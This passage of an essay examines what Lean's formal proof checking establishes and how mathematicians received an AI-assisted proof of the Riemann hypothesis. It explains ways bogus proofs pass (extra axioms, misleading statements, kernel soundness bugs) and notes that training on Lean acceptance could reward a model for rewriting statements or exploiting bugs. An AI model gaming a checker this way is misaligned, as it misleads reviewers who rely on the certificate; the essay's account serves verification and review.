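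Even if the weakness lasts, it only limits how much of mathematics AI does. Doctoral students often solve problems that their supervisors chose, using theories that other people built, and universities give them mathematics degrees for this work.

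## What a formal proof check establishes

Much of the case that AI can do mathematics rests on proofs that Lean has accepted but that few people, if any, have read in full. How much to rely on that acceptance depends on what Lean checks. A very small theorem can show the whole procedure.

### From the statement to the verdict

This Lean file proves that 6 is even and then asks which axioms the proof used:

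```lean
theorem six_is_even : ∃ k : Nat, 6 = 2 * k := by
  apply Exists.intro 3
  rfl

#print axioms six_is_even
```

The formal statement `∃ k : Nat, 6 = 2 * k` means that there is a natural number k (0, 1, 2 and so on) with 6 = 2 × k. The name `six_is_even` is only a label, and Lean would accept the same theorem under the name `riemann_hypothesis`.

The two lines after `by` are the proof script, a list of tactics. The first gives 3 as the value of k, which leaves 6 = 2 × 3 to prove. The second, `rfl` (short for "reflexivity"), proves an equation whose two sides work out to the same thing.

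From the script Lean builds a proof term, a single expression that contains the whole proof. Here it is short:

`Exists.intro 3 (Eq.refl 6)`

`Eq.refl 6` is a proof that 6 = 6, and `Exists.intro` combines the number 3 with a proof that 3 meets the condition. Most proof terms are much longer than their scripts, because a single tactic can run a long search and write out hundreds of steps.

Every expression in Lean has a type. The type of 3 is `Nat`, and the type of a proof is the statement it proves. To check the term, the kernel works out its type and compares that with the statement. Here it substitutes 3 for k, calculates 2 × 3, and finds that `Eq.refl 6` proves the resulting equation. If a faulty tactic had produced the same term with 4 instead of 3, the kernel would have rejected it because 6 does not equal 8. For a theorem about all numbers, the proof term is a function that takes any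 number and returns a proof for that number.

With this design, nobody has to trust the tactics, or the person or model that chose them. The course notes *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* describe tactics as programs that construct a certificate, which an independent checker validates. The criterion is named after the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn, who built one of the first proof checkers in the 1960s.

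### The list of axioms

The last line of the file lists the axioms behind the theorem, including those behind any earlier result it uses. For `six_is_even` there are none. Most advanced mathematics in Lean uses some or all of three axioms that the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes as standard and benign:

- `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other.
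- `Quot.sound` lets users treat related objects as equal, just as 1:00 and 13:00 are the same position on a clock face.
- `Classical.choice` picks an object from any collection that isn't empty, without indicating which one. With the other two, it yields the rule that every statement is either true or false.

Lean's editor can display two blue ticks beside a theorem that depends on something nobody has proved. A user can write `sorry` in place of a missing proof, or declare any statement a new axiom, including the theorem they are supposed to prove. A later theorem that relies on either can still get both ticks, but its list of axioms will show the dependence.

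In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* showed blue ticks beside a bogus proof of the theorem. The trick used a fault in one of Lean's functions for cutting up text strings, not in the kernel. An extra axiom in the list revealed the trick. Lean allows users to run compiled code and enter the result as an axiom, so a proof that does this is only as reliable as the code.

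If the list contains only the standard axioms and the kernel works correctly, a pass establishes that the formal statement follows from those axioms. People still have to trust the axioms, because Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Few mathematicians worry about this, because Lean's logic is about as strong as ordinary set theory with some well-known additions, and logicians have studied those for decades without finding a contradiction. A more common problem is a formal statement that doesn't mean what people think it means.

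### Statements that pass but mislead

In Lean, 3 − 5 = 0 if the numbers have type `Nat`. There are no negative natural numbers, but every Lean function must return a value for every input, so Lean's designers chose 0. In Mathlib, dividing by zero also gives 0. These conventions don't lead to contradictions, because the usual rules of arithmetic come with conditions. For example, Lean's library proves that (a − b) + b = a only when b ≤ a.

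The conventions can still make a hard statement easy. Consider this one:

For every N there are two different primes p and q, both greater than N, with (p − q)² ≤ 4.

With ordinary subtraction, this is the twin prime conjecture, which holds that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by exactly 2. Two different primes above 2 are both odd, so they can't differ by 1, and the condition doesn't let them differ by more than 2. But if p and q have type `Nat`, the author can put the smaller prime first. For N = 100, the primes 101 and 997 will do, because 101 − 997 = 0 in `Nat`. The formal version then follows from Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes. Lean would correctly accept this proof, but the proof would not establish the twin prime conjecture.

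A theorem can also have hypotheses that never hold:

```lean
theorem impostor (n : Nat) (h₁ : n < 3) (h₂ : 5 < n) :
    RiemannHypothesis := False.elim (by omega)
```

No number is both less than 3 and greater than 5, so the tactic `omega` can derive a contradiction from the two hypotheses, and `False.elim` turns a contradiction into a proof of anything. This technique also has legitimate uses. An example in the Lean Language Reference uses it to mark a branch of a program that can never run. It is easy to see that `impostor` does not prove the Riemann hypothesis, but impossible hypotheses are harder to notice when spread over several definitions. For example, a theorem about all non-commutative groups with a prime number of elements sounds substantial, but no such groups exist.

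Some supposed proofs contain no relevant theorem. Lean accepts a definition that only gives a name to a statement, and a careless reader may take it for a proof. On the Lean community's forum, Sweeney (2025), in *Alleged Collatz Conjecture proof*, asked others to examine a short file that contained no `sorry`. The Collatz conjecture states that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you always reach 1. Michael Rothgang replied that a proof of only 140 lines "feels impossible" and that the accompanying text looked like the work of a language model. Participants also mentioned AI-written "proofs" that only stated a trivial definition.

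Jones (2026), in *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, warns that a model may also rewrite a problem to make it easier and prove the new version without showing that it is equivalent to the original. Programmers often repair a program by changing what it is supposed to do, but the essay *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* points out that nobody can repair a proof that way, because changing the statement makes it a different theorem. If a developer trains a model to write proofs that Lean accepts and lets it write its own statements, the training will reward it for choosing easy ones.

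A formal statement can also leave out something important. In *who watches the watchers*, Kiran Gopinathan examined a file-compression library that ten AI agents had written and proved correct in Lean. Gopinathan found no errors in the proven code but found two bugs that the proofs didn't cover. One let an attacker stop the program from working, which no theorem had ruled out. The other was in the runtime, the software that runs compiled Lean programs.

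### How reviewers check a statement

The Lean Language Reference recommends different checks for honest proofs and for those that may try to deceive, and it puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the second group. For these it recommends a tool called comparator. Someone trustworthy first writes a challenge file that contains the theorem's statement, with `sorry` in place of the proof. The author then submits a solution. Comparator builds it in a sandbox, where hostile code can't reach the rest of the system. It accepts the solution only if

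- the statement matches the one in the challenge file, including every definition that it uses,
- the proof passes the chosen kernels, and
- the proof uses only permitted axioms.

Reviewers can therefore concentrate on the challenge file and the definitions behind it, whether the solution has ten lines or 17 million. They trace each definition back to ones they already trust and look for custom notation that might give a symbol an unusual meaning. They can also test the definitions, for example by checking that a definition of "prime" makes 2 prime and 1 not prime. If a theorem has many hypotheses, reviewers can ask for an example of an object that satisfies all of them, to rule out a theorem about objects that don't exist.

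The Riemann hypothesis is an example. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes its formal statement in Mathlib. The hypothesis concerns ζ, a function of complex numbers that is closely tied to the distribution of the primes. The formal statement is that if ζ(s) = 0, then the real part of s is 1/2, unless s is 1 or one of −2, −4, −6 and so on. Textbooks don't include the exception for 1 because ζ has no value there. Lean requires a value, so Mathlib supplies an arbitrary one and the statement excludes that point.

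A reviewer also has to confirm that the function called `riemannZeta` really is ζ. Mathlib contains a proof that, whenever the real part of s is greater than 1,

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

It also contains a proof that the function is differentiable everywhere except at 1. By a standard theorem of complex analysis, these two properties together determine the function everywhere except at 1. Loeffler and Stoll's paper appeared in a peer-reviewed journal in July 2025, 16 months before Alpöge released his proof, so nobody could have adjusted the statement to suit that proof.

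### Bugs in the kernel

A soundness bug lets the kernel accept a proof of `False`, a statement that can never be true. Any statement follows from `False`, so one such bug is enough to "prove" any theorem.

For a long time, such bugs seemed a minor risk. Schmalz (2012) asked on a mailing list for users of Isabelle, another proof assistant, when anyone had last found one in its core. Lawrence Paulson replied that he had never seen a soundness bug spoil a piece of work, but had often seen work spoiled by unrealistic models, incorrect axioms or proofs of irrelevant properties.

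Language models have since become good at finding soundness bugs. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), Patrick Hulin found one with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and Lean's developers released a fix on 22 July 2026. An attacker could exploit the bug only by running hostile code in the same process as the kernel, where simpler ways to cheat already existed.

A more serious bug followed within a week. Ramana Kumar produced a bogus Lean proof that the Collatz conjecture is false, and Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* reported that it also passed nanoda, a separate checker. When the kernel processes a certain kind of nested definition, it builds an auxiliary one. It was leaving out some unused parts of the original without checking them, which let Kumar hide a malformed expression there. Leonardo de Moura, quoted in *postmortem for lean kernel soundness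 bug 14576*, described the bug as a mistake in the program, not in Lean's logic. The developers had a fix within an hour of the report.

Nanoda didn't have that bug, but Kumar's proof also exploited an unrelated one in nanoda. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) says the kernel bug could get past comparator too. In August, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) listed fixes for five soundness problems, including the two from July. Two of the five could affect people who used comparator without an additional checker.

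The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) describes three more bugs, which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found with the company's internal models. In one, the kernel saved time by storing which expressions it had already found to be equal. If it had matched A with B and B with C, it also treated A and C as equal, although its own test might not have matched them directly. The result of a check could therefore depend on which checks came before it, and a specially built proof used this to derive `False`. Triggering another bug required overflowing a counter on a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory.

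Each of these September attacks required deliberately constructed input, so a mathematician writing an ordinary proof is very unlikely to trigger one by accident. This is less reassuring for AI, because if developers use Lean's acceptance of a proof as the score in training, an exploit scores as high as a real proof. Aaronson wrote in November that a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly use such faults to prove something false, though he saw no sign that any had.

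Aaronson also observed that no AI result with a Lean certificate had yet needed to be retracted, while several without one had. This is encouraging, but the record is short, and people are slow to find errors in proofs they don't read. However, once a kernel bug is repaired, anyone can recheck an old proof with the repaired kernel, and a proof that relied on the bug would fail.

### Independent checkers

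A second checker helps because a faulty proof must then pass both. Lean now comes with several checkers, including nanoda, written in the programming language Rust, and lean4lean, written in Lean itself. Comparator's strictest mode uses more than one. Mario Carneiro's paper *Lean4Lean* (2024) explains that Lean can be used to prove things about a checker written in Lean, and it proves parts of the kernel correct. The work also uncovered a soundness bug, which the developers fixed.

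The Lean Kernel Arena publicly tests proof checkers. In late November 2026 it listed 36 checkers, including some variants of one another, written in languages that included COBOL and assembly. Its tests included 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones, all of which the official kernel judged correctly. The official kernel took about 34 minutes to check Mathlib, and the fastest checker took about one. The lowest-ranked checker wrongly accepted six invalid proofs.

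Extra checkers protect very well against honest mistakes, but less well against an author who is deliberately trying to get a faulty proof accepted. Suppose, for illustration, that each of two checkers wrongly accepts one faulty proof in a thousand. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will accept only one in a million. But this calculation assumes that faulty proofs arise by chance. Kumar looked for a faulty proof that the official kernel and nanoda would both accept, and found one. One of Selsam's bugs was even simpler to use against both, because they had the same fault. Extra checkers also don't help with a misleading statement, which every checker will accept if the proof is valid.

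### The author and the explanation

The kernel's verdict depends only on the proof term, the statement, and the earlier definitions and results they use. It would be the same whether the author was an expert, a language model or a student who tried tactics at random until one worked. A reader who thinks models are unreliable can therefore still trust a proof that passes, though only as a proof of the formal statement. The check gives no evidence about whether the author understood the proof.

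A simple program could list every string of symbols in order of length and submit each to Lean. With unlimited time, it would find a proof of every theorem that Lean can prove, without understanding any of them. No real system could work this way, because with an alphabet of 100 symbols there are 10²⁰⁰⁰ strings of length 1,000. Something better than blind search must guide a model that writes thousands of lines of valid proof. But Lean's kernel would accept the same proof whatever guided the model, so finding out what guided it requires studying the model itself.

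A pass also doesn't explain why a theorem is true. The sum of the first n odd numbers is n². For example, 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. A formal proof can start from 1 = 1² and use the equation

n² + (2n + 1) = (n + 1)²

to go from each case to the next. The kernel accepts this, but many people find a picture more helpful. Draw a square of n rows of n dots, then add a row along one side, a column along another and a dot in the corner. This takes 2n + 1 new dots, the next odd number, and produces the next square. Someone who has seen the picture knows why the odd numbers are the right ones to add.

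### Riehl on proofs nobody can read

Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, told Science Friday in March 2026 that if an AI produces a proof in ordinary language that is beyond human understanding, there is an argument that mathematicians should "throw it in the garbage" and ask for a formal proof instead.

Riehl starts from the professional norm that mathematicians don't post a proof online unless they believe it, so a colleague's name on a paper gives readers some reason to take it seriously. She says models have no beliefs and are completely untrustworthy, so people should demand more of an AI's proof than of a person's. In her view, an AI that delivers a long and baffling proof "has not finished its job" and should also provide an explanation.

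In September 2025, Daniel Litt counted about 12 papers on the main mathematics preprint site whose titles or abstracts mentioned the Hodge conjecture, a problem with a million-dollar prize. As far as he could tell, 11 were AI-generated nonsense. An expert might need days to find the mistake in a long paper of this kind, while a proof assistant would automatically reject a faulty formal version.

Riehl's argument doesn't depend on whether models have beliefs. Even if a model believed every theorem it stated, readers would need evidence that its beliefs were reliable. The argument also applies to people. If a stranger posts 500 unreadable pages, mathematicians have little reason to work through them. Her rule covers only proofs people can't follow, so it gives no reason to reject a readable AI proof such as the one for the unit distance problem, which experts checked in prose.

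Litt was more optimistic about explanations. He saw no reason why an AI that could prove an impressive theorem shouldn't also explain it well. Riehl suggested that the explanation might be formal too, so that software could help check it. A formal explanation could help readers navigate a proof by dividing it into clearly stated lemmas. It couldn't replace the picture of the growing square, because the kernel can check only whether a lemma is true, not whether it helps anyone.

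### Nesterov on which proof is the real one

Riehl treats formal proof as a safeguard for when reading fails. Stepan Nesterov, a PhD student at Stanford, asks whether the informal or the formal proof is the real one. He compares proofs with algorithms, which also have an informal version that people can understand and a formal one that a machine can run. According to Nesterov, John von Neumann expected low-skilled staff to translate the informal version into the formal one, but this work became a highly skilled profession.

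Nesterov argues that the formal version has prevailed in software. People now think of a program as something that runs on a computer, whether or not anyone can explain how it works. A neural network can beat a grandmaster at chess or tell cats from dogs, even though nobody can find the reasons for its choices in its numbers. Mathematicians have kept both versions. They adopted Hilbert's formal definition of proof, which let them boast that their subject deals in completely objective truth. But Nesterov calls this "merely a convenient lie", because he knows of no mathematician who has tried to publish proofs written strictly in Hilbert's system.

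Bayer, Benzmüller and colleagues, in *Mathematical Proof Between Generations*, also see a striking difference between proof as mathematicians define it and proof as they use it. They warn that this gap endangers the special status of mathematics as an exact science, and suggest proof assistants could help close it. Philosophers who hold the Standard View would say the gap is smaller, because a good informal proof already corresponds to a formal one.

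A machine-written Lean proof that nobody can read comes closer to Hilbert's definition of a proof than almost anything in a journal, so a mathematician who denies that it is a proof has to give up that definition. A mathematician who accepts it as a proof can still object to Nesterov's comparison with software and Nguyen's comparison with satellite navigation, because mathematicians don't read proofs only for the answer.

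## How mathematicians received AI-written formal proofs

Many of the first long Lean proofs written by AI were of theorems that people had proved years earlier. Nobody doubted those theorems, so mathematicians argued about who deserved credit and whether the code was any good. With the Riemann hypothesis proof, the code came first, and nobody had a readable argument to compare it with.

### Theorems people had already proved

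In January 2024 Terence Tao and the number theorist Alex Kontorovich set out to formalise a strong version of the prime number theorem. It bounds the error in Li(x), the standard estimate of the number of primes up to x. For some positive constants C and c, and all x ≥ 2,

|π(x) − Li(x)| ≤ C x e^(−c√(log x)).

Mathematicians have known the strong form of the prime number theorem since 1899. Volunteers working to formalise it in Lean wrote a blueprint, a detailed prose proof divided into lemmas that people can formalise separately. After 18 months they had formalised a weaker bound. In September 2025 Math Inc. announced that its AI system, Gauss, had finished the strong version in three weeks, in about 25,000 lines of Lean. The company acknowledged that Gauss had relied on a prose outline and guidance from human experts. Gauss therefore saved a great deal of labour on a proof whose ideas were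 already known.

Gauss also completed the sphere-packing formalisation in early 2026. Sidharth Hariharan, Maryna Viazovska and their colleagues had already written a blueprint for the eight-dimensional case and part of the code. Bessis complained that the 200,000 new lines were hard to build on, and code that completes one proof can indeed be too specific for a library. For example, Lean's kernel will accept a proof that uses only 17 + 25 = 25 + 17, but a library needs the general rule a + b = b + a.

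AI-written code now has its own library, Tau Ceti, which builds on Mathlib. According to Lean's website, people plan the work, AI contributors write and review the code, and the kernel checks the proofs.

In a later, larger project, Anthropic produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines and asked Kevin Buzzard, who was leading a human effort to formalise the same theorem, to look at it. Buzzard describes what happened in a post on his Xena blog, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). His computer ran out of memory, and he told Anthropic that he could say nothing about the proof until he had seen it compile. The company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores, and the proof compiled.

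Another company, Axiom Math, formalised the classification of finite simple groups. The hard part to review is the statement, because it depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of the sporadic groups, 26 exceptions that fit no general family. Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully. He considers the proof itself the best evidence that they are right. The theorem is that a certain list of groups is complete, so if a definition described the wrong group, the list would probably be missing one and the theorem would be false. This argument doesn't rule out a definition that is too broad, since a list with extra groups can still be complete.

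### The announcement of 20 November

An AI had already proved a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis in October. The hypothesis says that the nontrivial zeros of the function ζ all have real part 1/2. Aaronson reports that the AI proof established that their real parts are at most 7/8. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this limits the error in estimating the number of primes up to x to x^(7/8), whereas the full hypothesis would limit it to √x. For x = 10²⁴, these limits are 10²¹ and 10¹². Aaronson thought the weaker theorem already had most of the consequences of the full hypothesis. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) noted that human experts had unpacked the October proof, but not other recent AI proofs.

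Alpöge released the proof of the full hypothesis without a paper. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) describes a four-page note and an archive of 175,187 Lean files, with about 819,000 theorems and lemmas. The archive also contained a proof of the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of ζ that govern primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, …. Alpöge explained that a prose version ran to more than 250,000 pages and that it would be wrong to post something so unreadable.

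Three days later he admitted that the page count was a joke. By then it had spread widely, and Thomas Bloom had said that the length surprised him more than the claim did. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the real figure was about 60,000 pages.

People also noticed that the announcement came a day after Anthropic's shares began trading. Alpöge denied any connection.

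### How the proof works in outline

Alpöge's argument descends from a method that Sergei Stepanov invented in the 1960s for a related problem about curves. Stepanov's method depends on multiplicity, the number of times a polynomial has the same root. For instance, (x − 1)³ has the root 1 with multiplicity three. A nonzero polynomial of degree d has at most d roots, counted with multiplicity, so if it vanishes m times at each of N points, then

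N ≤ d/m.

To show that an equation has few solutions, Stepanov looked for a polynomial of low degree that vanished many times at every solution. For example, if the polynomial has degree 1,000 and vanishes 50 times at every solution, the equation has at most 20 solutions.

Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to multiplicity. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating multiplicity with a long chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. For a sum over the primes up to X, the chain has about √X lifts.

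*How the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis is put together* (2026), an illustrated guide by Bartosz Naskręcki, explains what the chain is for. It yields an upper bound on combinations of sums over primes, of which the simplest is

G(y) = Σ Λ(n)(y/n − 1) − y log y + (1 + γ)y.

The sum runs over whole numbers n up to y. Λ(n) is log p if n is a power of a prime p, and 0 otherwise. The constant γ is about 0.577.

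Each nontrivial zero of ζ contributes a wave to G(y), and the wave's height grows like y raised to the real part of the zero. The proof shows that the sums stay below a bound only slightly higher than √y throughout certain intervals from Y to Y^(3/2), with Y as large as one likes. A zero with real part 0.7 would produce waves that grow like y^0.7, which would eventually exceed this bound. An upper bound is enough because a wave that goes down has to come up again.

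So no zero has a real part above 1/2. The nontrivial zeros also come in pairs, ρ and 1 − ρ, so a zero with real part 0.3 would have a partner with real part 0.7, which the argument has just ruled out. Every nontrivial zero must therefore have real part 1/2.

This second half of the proof uses classical methods, and a number theorist can follow it. Nearly all the difficulty is in establishing the ceiling. After a very early look, Tao wrote in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the argument seemed to need the full power of modern work on the Langlands program, which concerns the many links between number theory and symmetry.

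### Was it correct?

Anyone who knew the problem's history had reason to be suspicious, since people announce wrong proofs of the Riemann hypothesis every year. But Buzzard had published four tests for AI-written Lean proofs eight days before the announcement, so nobody could say that the reviewers had chosen their standards to suit this proof. He wanted reviewers to confirm that the Lean statement means the same as the theorem in prose, that the code compiles, that the proof is of that exact statement, and that it doesn't rely on a kernel bug. The Lean and Mathlib communities went through these tests one by one when they certified the proof on 21 November. Dozens of people had compiled the code by then, and all had obtained the same raw proof file.

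Andrew Sutherland of MIT published a running table of results from the first day, in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The raw proof is about 62 gigabytes. The independent checker nanoda accepted it in 28 minutes on a large machine, and con-leche, whose developers have proved that it cannot accept a false proof if set theory is consistent, took just over three minutes. Sutherland also listed the problems that came up, none of which was a rejection. Older versions of two checkers couldn't handle one of the definitions, and five files exceeded lean4lean's time limit but passed when he raised it.

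Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, ran his own checks on the university's servers. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he reports that every file compiled, that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, and that the kernel and nanoda both accepted the proof.

Rubinstein and Sutherland both used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to run these checks. The agent only started the checking programs and did not determine their results, so Claude was not judging its own work. Rubinstein also published his scripts, which lets anyone who distrusts the agent run the checks without it.

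One further test concerned the meaning of the theorem. Guy Robin proved in 1984 that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to a statement about ordinary whole numbers. Write σ(n) for the sum of the divisors of n, so that σ(12) = 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 6 + 12 = 28. Robin's inequality says that for every n above 5,040,

σ(n) < e^γ n log log n.

Maier reports that volunteers combined Alpöge's proof with an existing formalisation to derive this inequality in Lean. Someone who doesn't trust Mathlib's definition of ζ can therefore look at a consequence stated without ζ.

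Some of the longest runs, including one that Buzzard was waiting for, were still going when the two communities issued their certificate. But no checker ever rejected the proof. The Association for Human Mathematics expressed its doubts on the day of the announcement, before most of this evidence was available.

On 20 November, Vakil (2026) posted a human-written proof of the same theorem, a draft by Alessandro Masullo, in *Hurried Announcement*. Masullo had used no AI, and Brian Conrad, a colleague of Vakil's at Stanford, had been studying the draft closely for months and thought it looked good. Torres puts its length at 940 pages. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it. A gap in a draft may turn out to be repairable, as the one in Andrew Wiles's proof was. Still, mathematicians had much better grounds that day for believing the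 AI-written formal proof than Masullo's draft, even though they couldn't read the formal proof.

### From 17 million lines to 76,000

Jay (2026) writes in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, a report for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, that only one of the archive's files contained any comments. Volunteers who mapped the code found that the final argument takes up only 6.6% of it. The rest builds the tools the argument uses, including much established mathematics that nobody had put into Lean before.

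The volunteers then tried to shorten the proof. Paul-Olivier Dehaye, a former zeta function researcher, followed their progress. According to his *News from the front lines of AI disruption* (2026), they had cut the code by about a fifth, to 13.7 million lines, before Luke Sernau and his colleagues at Anthropic posted a complete rewrite, made with Claude, on 25 November. One edition has about 300,000 lines of code with explanatory notes, and the other has about 76,000 lines. The original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful machine, and the new version takes an hour or two on an ordinary one.

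Sernau's group wrote a shorter argument for the same theorems. Deleting unused code can't do this, because it leaves the argument unchanged. Rubinstein found that the theorem statements were identical to the originals, and by the next day six kernels had accepted the shorter version.

Jay estimates that 76,000 lines would correspond to fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics. This estimate uses the figure from Alpöge's joke, that the original corresponded to 250,000 pages. With the true figure of 60,000, the same calculation gives about 310 pages. Neither estimate is very reliable, because tightly written code probably needs more explanation per line.

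The episode resembles what happened with sphere packing. Dehaye had been building a shorter version of the proof with the help of AI agents, and he writes that Anthropic, "with massive resources, beat me to it". His first reaction was to publish everything he had, to establish the priority of his work and the human agency behind it. Two days after the rewrite appeared, volunteers had merged more than 2,000 further changes, but the final theorem depended on only 1.5% fewer results.

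### Who did the work?

Marcus objected to social media posts that gave AI all the credit. In his account, a brilliant mathematician drove a months-long collaboration, and Claude could not have found the proof without him. Marcus also stressed that both relied heavily on Lean and Mathlib, which people had spent years building.

Alpöge says he contributed less to the last stage. He had seen two ideas, one of them new, work together in a simplified setting, and he steered Claude towards a similar situation. From then on, Claude kept surprising him. Claude suggested the length of the chain of theta lifts, and he writes that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He admits he hasn't mastered large parts of the argument.

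These two accounts are compatible. Alpöge chose the problem and found the approach, and Claude supplied most of the technical work and at least one essential idea. If two people had divided the work this way, both would be authors. Marcus's claim about what AI could not have done alone has less support, because nobody seems to have reported giving the same model the problem without guidance. The collaboration is also hard to reconstruct in detail. Alpöge published a timeline that runs from 6 October to 16 November, but Claude compiled it, and for the parts where Claude was the expert, Alpöge was paraphrasing Claude's own summary.

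Marcus is right that the pair relied on Mathlib, but the original proof was about seven times as long as Mathlib, so most of what it needed wasn't there. He may also be right that the method won't transfer to medicine or business, which have no equivalent of Lean's kernel. He compares the result to Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory over Garry Kasparov, an amazing feat that didn't generalise to much else. That is a reasonable warning to investors, but it doesn't diminish the mathematical result, since few mathematicians expect their theorems to be useful in business.

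Aaronson titled his post on the proof "The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis" to mock people who call AI models stochastic parrots. Many readers on social media, who agreed with him about the models, took the title literally and scolded him for demeaning the models that had just proved the theorem. He added a note citing Poe's Law, the adage that no irony on the internet is obvious enough for everyone.

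### Attempts to explain the proof

On the day of the announcement, Tao ranked three new AI-assisted results by how well people had "digested" them. A proof about Euler's equations for fluids, which Alpöge, Tristan Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu had written up for human readers, was first. A proof about the Navier–Stokes equations without an outside force was second. Its strategy was clear, but the paper still needed proper writing. The Riemann proof was last. Tao expected digesting it to take some time, though he saw an advantage in having a human author people could ask.

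Aaronson wrote that mathematicians would be satisfied only when they could explain and reconstruct the ideas for themselves, which he thought would probably take years. A commenter on Marcus's post asked whether a "black box" that no one understands is a solution at all. De Toffoli and Duede make a similar complaint when they charge that the triumph is empty. Verification by the proof assistant's kernel doesn't address any of these complaints.

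Mathematicians started trying to explain the proof almost at once. Rubinstein posted a 164-page guide the day after the announcement and a 265-page version a day later, both written with the help of Claude and AI tools from two other companies. The guide tries to explain the proof in the style of classical number theory. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, which plays the role of the ceiling, and reduces that inequality to thirteen hypotheses, none of which it proves outright.

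On 1 December hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne discuss the proof, as Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports. The next day Holtz (2026) gave a short derivation in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* that needs the prime sum only at the fourth powers (1, 16, 81, 256 and so on), and only as an average. She too leaves the crucial arithmetic bound unproved.

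Within two weeks, these expositions had made the second half of the proof readable, sooner than Aaronson's forecast would suggest. The harder half remains in Lean, and nobody seems to have published a complete, human-readable account of it. Alpöge says he intends to write the argument up properly and expects others to find much shorter versions.

Some evidence already suggests that the ideas can be reused. Marcus wrote on 22 November that, as far as he had heard, the proof had introduced no new techniques. A week later, *The Extended Riemann Hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions of totally real fields* (Axiom Math, 2026) extended the method to larger number systems, such as the numbers a + b√2 where a and b are fractions. The new proof assumes three published results, and Lean has checked the deduction from them. The extension counts against Marcus's remark, because a method that works on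 a new family of problems is a technique. But Axiom Math is an AI company, so its paper is weaker evidence that people have learned the technique.

### When the code comes first

People can already learn why Fermat's Last Theorem is true from Wiles's papers and the books that followed, so it matters little that nobody wants to read the 13 million lines of Anthropic's formalisation. Mathematicians judge a formalisation of a known proof on what it adds, which is certainty and perhaps some reusable code. They also ask whether it has taken the credit from volunteers who were doing the same job more carefully.

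The code was the only source for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians usually translate prose into a formal proof, but here they had to translate the formal proof into prose to get at the ideas. Unreadable code was therefore a much more serious fault than it was for Fermat's Last Theorem, which already had a prose proof. For the same reason, Anthropic's readable edition was more useful to them than a tidier formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem would have been.

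A new theorem isn't necessarily harder to certify than an old one. The Riemann hypothesis can be stated in one line of Lean, using definitions that experts had vetted long before. The classification of finite simple groups is decades old, but its formal statement rests on thousands of lines that perhaps nobody has examined. Reviewers could be surer of what Alpöge had proved than of what Axiom Math had.

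Alpöge's readers knew that they had only code, but results that come with both prose and code can be the most confusing. Buzzard writes on Xena that about 290 of OpenAI's October results came with Lean code, and that in around 38 of these the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI hadn't claimed otherwise, but a hurried reader could assume that Lean had checked the whole paper. Torres describes a similar finding by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, that the formal proof of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result doesn't correspond to the written one. The theorem can still be true in such a case, since Lean's kernel has accepted a proof of it, but a mathematician who studies the paper is studying an argument that Lean never checked.

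## How the two disputes differ

Critics who call Claude a stochastic parrot argue that it doesn't understand what it writes. Critics who call its Riemann proof an empty triumph, such as De Toffoli and Duede, object that mathematicians don't understand the proof. Either objection could hold without the other, since Claude might understand every line of a proof that baffles its readers, or understand nothing of a proof it wrote that any student could follow.

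| | What critics deny | Whose understanding is missing | Evidence that could count | Would a perfect record of correct proofs answer it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic-parrot argument | That a system trained on text alone can mean or understand anything | The model's | Tasks where following the meaning conflicts with familiar wording; internal states that track facts | It would count against the 2020 prediction of failure, but not against the phrase as a description |
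| Objection from process | That models reach their answers by reasoning | The model's | Altered problems, new problems and experiments on the network's internal calculations | Partly, if the problems were varied enough |
| Objection from justification | That a model's proof gives a mathematical reason to believe the theorem | The reader's, where people can't check the proof | Whether people or a proof assistant can check the proof in question | No, because reliability isn't the issue |
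| Objection from understanding | That a proof nobody understands achieves the aim of mathematics | The human reader's | Whether people can explain, teach and reuse the ideas | No |

### What a perfect record would show

Suppose a model submits 10,000 proofs of new theorems and Lean accepts them all. If the model was trained only on text, this record would count against Bender and Koller's 2020 argument, which implies that such a system would eventually fail. It wouldn't affect Bender's current position that the phrase "stochastic parrots" describes models and isn't a hypothesis.

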